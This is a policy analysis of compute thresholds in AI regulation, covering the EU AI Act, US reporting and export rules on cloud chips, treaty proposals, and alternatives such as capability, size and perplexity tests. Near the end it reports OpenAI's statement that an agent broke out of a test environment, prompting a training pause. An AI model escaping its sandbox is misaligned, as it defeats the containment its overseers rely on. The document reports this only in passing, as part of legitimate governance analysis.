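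A more recent comparison suggests faster erosion. GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At the eight-month rate, a model below the EU threshold would catch up after 22 months. Only eight months after GPT-5's release, V4 Pro did about as well in CAISI's tests, with training compute very close to the threshold. That would mean a halving time of about three months. But the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and V4 Pro may have gained from training on stronger models' outputs.

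At the eight-month halving rate, matching what a 10²⁶ FLOP run could achieve in mid-2024 would take a sixty-fourth of the compute by mid-2028. The cost would fall in proportion, from Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million to about $1.1 million.

As of late 2026, Heim and Koessler's estimate of $1 million by 2028 looks a little low on these assumptions. Rents have risen since they made it, and the same calculation at $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation gives about $3 million. The cost would have to halve about every six months to reach $1 million by mid-2028. On Epoch AI's best guess that the cost falls tenfold each year, however, it had already reached $1 million by the autumn of 2026.

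Models below the threshold can become more capable and still fall further behind the frontier. If the leaders multiply their training compute by five every year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, each year's new abilities start further above the threshold and stay covered for 19 months longer than the previous year's. The longer coverage depends on the leaders using ever larger training runs, and OpenAI's grew much more slowly than fivefold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

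### Raising or lowering the threshold

Lawmakers who want to keep a threshold up to date have to decide whether it should follow models' abilities or the size of the largest training runs. The 10²⁵ threshold would have had to fall at the eight-month rate, to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026, to keep covering the same abilities as when the AI Act entered into force. Keeping its place relative to the largest runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, would have meant raising it to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost 500 times as high.

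The lower threshold would put the heavier EU duties on small developers such as Arcee and the Allen Institute. Renting the compute for a training run at that threshold costs about $1.7 million. With the higher threshold, Grok 4 would be the only model in the coverage table still above it.

Heim and Koessler see a dilemma in adjusting the threshold as algorithms improve. Better algorithms make a model trained with the same compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more start-ups and academics train such models, so a low threshold places a burden on more of the developers least able to bear it and gives the regulator more developers to supervise. Cheaper chips also increase the number of developers, but they don't make a training run of a given size more dangerous. A regulator can also safely raise the threshold if experience shows that the models it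 covers do little harm, or if society gets better at defending itself.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act leaves unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. It tells the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. "State of the art" suggests a threshold that rises with the frontier, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the reference to hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because more efficient hardware affects who can afford a training run but not what the resulting model can do.

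Political pressure in the EU has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Mistral is the obvious beneficiary, since the estimated training compute for its Large 2 model is twice the current threshold. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act.

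The Commission had not updated the threshold by the summer of 2026, and the text of 27 July still sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that level in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Choosing to leave the threshold unchanged burdens followers, because those that keep scaling up to stay near the frontier will cross it one after another.

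An automatic rule for setting the threshold would avoid repeated negotiations. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run. If Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cover GPT-5 but no longer cover Mistral and Cursor. However, one company's wasteful run, as Grok 4's seems to have been, could raise the threshold enough to exempt its more efficient rivals.

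### Does compute predict risk?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker rejects the premise behind all these thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises her view that the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. How people use a model also affects what it can do.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. The harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves.

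The evidence on entrants supports Hooker's argument about individual models. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly equal scores but fall on opposite sides of both the EU and the American thresholds. But in the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute explained most of the performance of the best models, so it is a better guide to which developers can lead than to which can follow closely.

The laws also don't count compute that developers and users add after training. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari surveyed the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none imposes duties based on this compute. The laws in California and New York likewise define covered models by their training. The amount a user spends on an answer therefore doesn't change a model's total compute under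 any of these rules.

Small developers can use extra compute when a model runs to offer more capability than their training compute suggests, without crossing a threshold. But someone must pay for that compute with every use, so heavy use favours companies with many chips. Training compute is also much easier for a regulator to count than the compute used by every later user, because the developer pays for it only once.

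Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker that a threshold should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators would then test those models' abilities and risks to decide what safeguards a developer needs. Heim and Koessler think cruder measures should carry lighter duties. The EU partly follows this approach by letting providers contest the presumption of risk. The defence is weaker for risky models that fall below the threshold, because they don't get the closer look. Regulators need another way to reach those models, such as the Commission's power to designate a model.

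Much therefore depends on the rules that apply above the threshold. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers to get government permission before they start a run above some large threshold, and again before they release the model. It lists as one of the plan's main challenges that a compute threshold may not adequately filter out safe models. Requiring permission for a safe model would quickly become expensive for a firm that rents its chips. If it had already reserved chips for a 90-day run and then waited 90 days for permission, it would pay as much for idle chips as for the run itself.

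## Reporting by hardware owners and cloud providers

Thresholds on training compute rely on developers to add up their own operations and report the total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found no independent technical check on those totals. When a developer rents chips, only the developer knows what it is training, but other companies have some information about the run. The owner of the cluster knows where the chips are and their combined computing power. The cloud provider that rents them out knows who the tenant is and how many GPU-hours it has bought.

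The hardware owner and the cloud provider are often the same company, but what it has to report depends on whether the law covers its hardware or its customers. A report on its hardware reveals almost nothing about a small customer, but if the law covers customers, the company could reveal more about that customer than the customer's own report would.

### What an owner's report leaves out

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold for hardware as well as one for models. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The threshold applied only to chips with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, because large training runs need fast connections.

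A cluster needs 100,000 H100s to perform 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 on 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify a number format, so it was unclear whether it covered clusters of between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Those chips' combined peak speed is 3% of the reporting threshold for clusters at 16-bit precision and 6% at 8-bit. The owner of a 100,000-H100 cluster would file the same report whether the cluster finished one such run in three days or hosted 31 tenants that each took 90 days to finish one.

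| How the developer gets 3,200 H100s | Owner's report under the 2023 order | Provider's customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Rents them in a cluster of 100,000 | Lists the cluster but not the tenant | Identify the tenant |
| Rents them in a cluster of 5,000 | None | Identify the tenant |
| Owns them | None | None |

A developer with its own small cluster is therefore the hardest to detect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of its own chips, about 2% of the hardware threshold. If such a developer's model also stays below the model threshold, nobody has to report anything. By contrast, xAI's first Memphis cluster, with 100,000 H100s, was large enough to reach the hardware threshold.

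The order's two thresholds did not match. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold for models, takes about 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. A cluster of that size fell below the hardware threshold, so a developer could have had to report its model while the cluster's owner had nothing to report. The hardware threshold helped the government identify who could train the very largest models, but it was of little use for finding the developers following them.

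### What a provider can see

Cloud providers already keep most of the relevant records because they need them to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari lists the type and number of chips, hours used, network layout, power draw and network traffic, and rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. A provider can see all of this without reading a customer's code or data.

The records also exist before training starts. A customer that wants 3,200 closely connected chips for three months has to negotiate for them, and the order suggests a large training run.

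Records from hardware owners and cloud providers include the compute used for experiments, which model thresholds mostly leave out. MiniMax, which rents all its research compute, spends $141 million a year on it. At $2.74 an hour, that would buy about 51 million GPU-hours, seven times as many as a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. Each of the company's 2025 models took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, but a regulator that saw its cloud bills would recognise MiniMax as a serious developer.

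A provider's figures are less useful for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a legal threshold. The provider sees GPU-hours, but the number of operations in each hour depends on utilisation. Seven million H100-hours yield 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 60%, so a model trained with those hours could fall on either side of the EU's limit. The provider also doesn't know how the customer divided the hours among final runs, experiments and discarded models.

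It is even harder to establish what the chips are being used for, because training a model and running it for users both keep thousands of them busy. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes them technically unable to see a customer's data. It suggests relying on the kind of cluster, the network and the GPU-hours, which tend to differ between the two uses.

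Software can help distinguish AI training from other computing jobs. Ansari cites classifiers that, in a cooperative setting, used power, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Accuracy drops when a training run is split across several providers. Even at 95% accuracy, many flags are wrong when training is rare. If one job in 20 is a training run and the classifier errs equally often on both kinds of job, it flags 95 of every 1,000 jobs, and half of those flags are wrong. The problem is smaller if a provider checks only the few customers with thousands of chips, since it can ask them what they are running.

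A cloud provider cannot see a customer's total compute if the customer also rents from other providers. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Some developers might also hide their work from regulators.

### Know your customer

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones to the government. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a similar know-your-customer rule for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who was using their most advanced chips.

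The full checks would apply only to very large users. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, and reviewing it regularly. Renting enough H100s to match GPT-4's training compute would cost around $40 million at October 2026 prices. Providers would add up each customer's GPU-hours and set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off its access.

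A provider would collect three kinds of information:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board
- the names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it
- a general description of what the computing power is for, and in some cases details of anyone the customer sublets it to

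It would check these against government registers, keep records, and watch for changes, such as a customer that ordered chips to run a model but seemed to be training one.

The provider would keep most of this information to itself. It would report a customer to the US Department of Commerce only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include being on a sanctions or export-control list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than today's best models need. An ordinary start-up might pass every check without the government hearing of it. To find capable followers this way, a regulator would need routine reports on all large customers or the right to request the records.

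Whether a developer exceeds the limit also depends on where it is set and what the provider counts. A single run of 10²⁵ FLOP equals 48% of GPT-4's compute, just short of the first warning. If the provider also counts experiments, which cost followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai several times as much as their final runs, the same developer would be well over the limit.

The mid-sized entrants of 2025 and 2026 have not matched Egan and Heim's expectation that there would be few borderline cases. Egan and Heim thought customers would use either far less compute than the limit or far more, but the best-documented models from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek took between a fifth and a half of GPT-4's compute.

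### The American proposals of 2024

US efforts to verify cloud customers' identities began as a measure against cyberattacks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify and record the identity of foreign account holders. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined both requirements.

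The rule would have required cloud providers to report on their tenants, which the cluster threshold did not. But it covered only foreign customers, so an American provider might have had to report a start-up in Paris but would not have had to report one in California.

The second proposal came in September 2024 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) lists two triggers for reporting: training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and having a cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second with links of 300 gigabits a second or faster. The order had set the network requirement at 100 gigabits a second, so the proposal would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. Companies would have reported every quarter on their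 plans for the next six months.

According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the reporting duty fell on those who develop the models covered by the proposal and those who acquire or possess the covered clusters, so cloud providers would not have had to report on their tenants. A small firm using 10²⁵ FLOP on rented chips would not have had to report as either a developer or a cluster owner.

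BIS argued that it needed the information to make sure AI systems were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for foreign adversaries to misuse. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds.

The Commerce Department had not completed either rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed much of the basis for reports on AI training but left the 2021 order on cloud customers' identities in place. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the September proposal as not finalised. Ansari nevertheless concludes that the order proved that reporting by cloud providers is workable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the system's main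 rules never took effect.

### Export rules on rented chips

The United States now requires data centres to investigate large customers, but the rule is meant to keep computing power from China and other countries under an American arms embargo. For years, companies from these countries could rent chips that they could not buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, confirmed in 2014, that export law did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud.

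The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to obtain a licence to ship advanced chips if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries or in Macau. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already serve such a customer must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. BIS decides applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

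"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the figure is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the speed doubles as the bits halve. This removes the ambiguity of the 2023 threshold. The limit comes to

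12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

The limit of 750 H100s is less than a hundredth of the 2023 threshold. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, less than DeepSeek used to train V3. A Chinese developer that rents 3,200 H100s abroad for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses more than four times the limit. Linked data centres count as one if their operator runs them as a unified whole.

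The rule shows that a government can set a hardware limit low enough to cover near-frontier training and make data centres and exporters check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. But the licence requirement depends on nationality, so an American or European start-up using the same 3,200 chips needs no licence, and the government learns nothing about its training run.

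American lawmakers have meanwhile worked on several bills:

- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes it as still moving through Congress on 30 July.
- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).
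- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, says that it was in the House's annual defence bill on 8 December and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

The Remote Access Security Act also matters for the November rule. When Senator McCormick introduced the Senate version, his office (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access to chips. BIS has got around this by attaching the licence to the chips rather than to their rental. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, argues that the bill would make the bureau's authority clear, but that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow.

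None of these bills would give regulators a general view of who is training large models. Voluntary reports would cover suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, which most small entrants have nothing to do with. Checking a chip's location can show that someone has smuggled it into another country, but not who is renting it.

### Costs, privacy and providers abroad

Judging by bank rules, customer checks can become very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect a scheme for AI chips to cost far less because it would affect only a few customers of a few large cloud companies. Those companies already negotiate contracts of the size the scheme would cover individually and check that the customer can pay.

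This reply holds only if the limit is high. Specialist GPU clouds have multiplied since 2023, and start-ups often use the smaller ones. A provider with 800 H100s would need about two years to supply one customer with GPT-4's training compute, so Egan and Heim's limit would hardly affect it. With a limit of 750 chips, the same provider would have to look closely at any customer that rents nearly all of its capacity.

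Cloud companies were also not set up for this burden. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that they have built their compliance systems on nearly twenty years of assuming that computing power is not an export. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) relayed the research firm SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Most of that cost comes from refusing customers rather than identifying them. The delays and cancellations may even have helped other small firms by contributing to the fall in some rents that month.

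Privacy objections concern both personal details and business secrets. Egan and Heim address the concern about business secrets by limiting the scheme to information that providers already have for billing. They acknowledge that demands to inspect code or data would provoke a backlash, and cite the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple as an example of the tension between security and privacy.

Some cloud providers compete with their customers, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic. Requiring customers to explain the purpose of each large order would tell these providers more about a competitor's plans. A developer could instead send the explanation directly to the regulator, and the provider would confirm only the customer's identity and GPU-hours.

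Adding up a customer's use across providers is also a problem because competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that American authorities have allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks, and they suggest official guidance for cloud providers. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

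Enforcement would require a regulator that understands the business better than today's governments do. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

A national rule can also drive customers to foreign providers. Egan and Heim worried that an American scheme would make foreign clouds more attractive, and that a complete ban on Chinese customers would push China to build its own. They argued that renting out computing power gives a government more control than selling chips, because a provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off access, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

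SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. The United States would then know less about those training runs than it could have learned from cloud providers' records. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Egan and Heim's main reply is that the United States has unusual influence. American companies own most of the world's large data centres, and foreign ones depend on American chips, so Washington could make customer checks a condition of supply. The November rule works similarly, since it applies to data centres wherever they are. Egan and Heim would still rather begin with diplomacy, and propose an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. American leverage is weaker over a provider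 that uses chips from Chinese manufacturers.

### The much lower limits in treaty proposals

Some researchers want an international agreement to stop or slow the development of more powerful AI, and they propose hardware limits far lower than any in American law. In November 2025, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty. Under the treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor, and nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute's work, suggest a limit of eight advanced chips in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

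| Rule or proposal | Limit | Equivalent in H100s | FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | 10²⁰ operations a second | 100,000 (16-bit) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | GPT-4's training compute | 6,800 for 90 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| US rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | 16 H100s | 16 | 5 × 10²² |

Sixteen H100s fill two servers and cost perhaps $640,000 at $40,000 each. They would take almost 50 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is set this low to avoid guessing how much compute a dangerous model will need after several more years of better algorithms.

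The limit on clusters would affect an ordinary entrant very differently from the limit on training. A start-up that rents chips in a large data centre could continue to do so, because the facility would deal with the inspectors. A university or small firm with three servers in its own building would have to register and accept monitoring, or move them. Renting would become the easier way to get even modest amounts of compute, and almost every tenant would be using chips in a place that a regulator could inspect.

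The training limit would be much harder on entrants. Among the models that the previous section compared with legal thresholds, only INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would have banned training both GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which a non-profit trained for $2.75 million. The leaders would have to stop too, so small firms would not fall further behind, but they could not train a new model close to today's best.

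Such agreements would need ways to check what chips are doing, and Ansari finds that the most useful of these are the least developed. One design would build counters into the chip using 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, together about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Each block would let the chip work only until an authorised allowance ran out. Unlike billing records, a tally on the chip would stay with it when it moved from one provider to another.

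H100s already have performance counters, but they are meant for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on visits, power readings and providers' records. Power readings can reveal a large cluster, but 16 H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, and power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

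## Tests other than compute and their effect on entry

Training-compute thresholds can miss leading developers as well as the firms that follow them. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is the threshold in California and New York. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there adds that McCandlish said only "most", so the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

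McCandlish wants regulators to look beyond the size of single training runs and consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. Lawmakers have not settled on a replacement for compute thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, finds that the rules mostly agree on what developers must do, such as assessing risks and publishing a safety plan, but differ on what to govern. Some possible tests would not cover a small firm close to the frontier, while others would cover it at a cost it could hardly afford.

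### Company size

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws cover large developers, whatever models they train. Such a law could reach a company's experiments and the models it uses only internally. It would also exempt small firms, so its effect on entry would depend on how it measures size.

California and New York use revenue to decide which developers above the compute threshold have the heaviest duties. But developers often build capable models long before they earn much revenue. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the $500 million limit, and in June 2026 released a model six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year almost two years after it released V3.

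Research spending is an earlier signal. A threshold of $100 million a year in spending on research compute would cover MiniMax, at $141 million, and Z.ai, at $216 million. It would leave out Arcee, which spent $20 million on a whole family of models. A threshold of $1 billion would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but none of these three.

A spending test can also treat renters and owners differently. A developer that rents 3,200 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour spends $77 million. One that bought the same chips at $40,000 each would record about $36 million in depreciation for the year, plus power and space. If the law uses accounting costs, the renter reaches the limit with less computation than the owner.

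*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes common accounting standards to make such tests harder to game. It also warns against discouraging responsible risk reduction. If safety research counts towards the limit, a firm just below it has a reason to do less of that research.

A law can combine a compute threshold with a test of developer size. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. This would cover more models from leading developers without adding duties for small firms whose models exceed the same threshold. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

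### Capability tests

A capability test would apply to a near-frontier developer however little it spent. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities are a better guide to risk than compute, but think test results come too late to serve as a first filter. A developer can plan to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, but it finds out whether its model exceeds a capability limit only after paying for most of the training.

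Using test results to decide whom the law covers also poses a practical difficulty, because someone has to test every model that might qualify. Public benchmarks could cheaply narrow the list of models to test. For example, Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, which would be reason enough for a regulator to run its own tests.

Government testing keeps costs low for entrants because they don't have to build their own testing departments. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 itself, and a regulator can download and test any open-weight model. But testing after release is too late to stop dangerous weights from spreading, because nobody can recall every copy.

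The choice of tests also affects which models a law covers. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but was far behind at rewriting programs. A limit based on mathematics would have covered both models, while one based on software work might have covered only GPT-5.5. A law aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons therefore needs tests of those abilities, with questions that developers cannot train for.

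Requiring approval before release would be much harder on entrants. *Certified Safe* bases its proposal on how American regulators certify aircraft. The developer would propose experiments to meet each safety requirement, and the regulator would verify the results. *Certified Safe* predicts that few models would need approval because dangerous ones are expensive to train, but this is less reassuring if followers can match last year's frontier for a fraction of the price.

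Even a short review could substantially reduce a new model's market share. *Certified Safe* notes that a 1938 law gave American drug regulators 60 days to reject a new drug and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a frontier model lost half its share in 12 weeks. If a model's potential share falls as quickly while it waits for approval, a 60-day review would reduce that share by about 40%, and a 180-day review by more than three quarters. The leading developers would have to wait too, but they could sell their older models in the meantime.

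### Designation by a regulator

When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, Annex XIII of the AI Act also requires it to consider the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

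Designation can reach a capable newcomer without burdening every other small firm. It discourages entry mainly by creating uncertainty. A start-up deciding whether to spend $20 million on a model cannot be sure which duties it will have, and it cannot recover the money if those duties make the product unprofitable. Published criteria and deadlines would reduce this risk.

The United States is a less predictable example. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." A large company can delay a product and negotiate, but a newcomer with one model and a few months of cash may run out of money while it waits.

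### Number of users

A law could also apply only once a model becomes popular. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, placing its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, but nobody knows before release how many users a model will have.

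A test based on the number of users places little burden on entrants, which begin with few customers and can grow before they have to comply. It suits harms that increase with use, such as bad medical advice, but is a poor fit for catastrophic misuse, where a single capable user may be enough. Developers also can't count the people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Models derived from a covered one

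Lawmakers deleted the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models, which applied if the compute cost more than $5 million, but it would probably have caught little anyway. The teacher had to be a frontier model under the law, which meant more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less. Distillation itself is also very cheap. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4 billion tokens from R1. One pass through that data takes

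6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

which costs about $1,500 at October 2026 rents. For a model of the same size, even the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost only about $37,000 to train on.

A $5 million limit could matter only if the law counted all the student's training, including pre-training. V3's GPU-hours would cost $7.6 million at October rental prices, so a similar model with a covered teacher would exceed the limit. But the regulator would have to prove that the model had a covered teacher. The best evidence is usually in the records of the company that sells access to the teacher, and that company is also a competitor. An entrant might have to document the origin of its training data to answer a rival's accusation.

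The EU's rule for modified models, which applies when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, has the same weakness. It measures the compute a firm adds, and a small addition can greatly increase a model's ability. Covering every derived model would remove this weakness, but it would also impose duties on thousands of people who adapt open-weight models for harmless purposes.

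### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It comes directly from pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

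*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal under which developers would agree not to pass a training limit until they had met a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity, as OpenAI measures it, falls to about 0.68–0.70.

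Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, adopted the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ." They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

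Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious developers fall behind. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

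Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models harder to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 400. If one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.6, and their perplexities are 7.4 and 5.0. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference if everyone used the same test text.

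#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

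| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

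He also thinks companies could evade a limit at almost no cost. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, they could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

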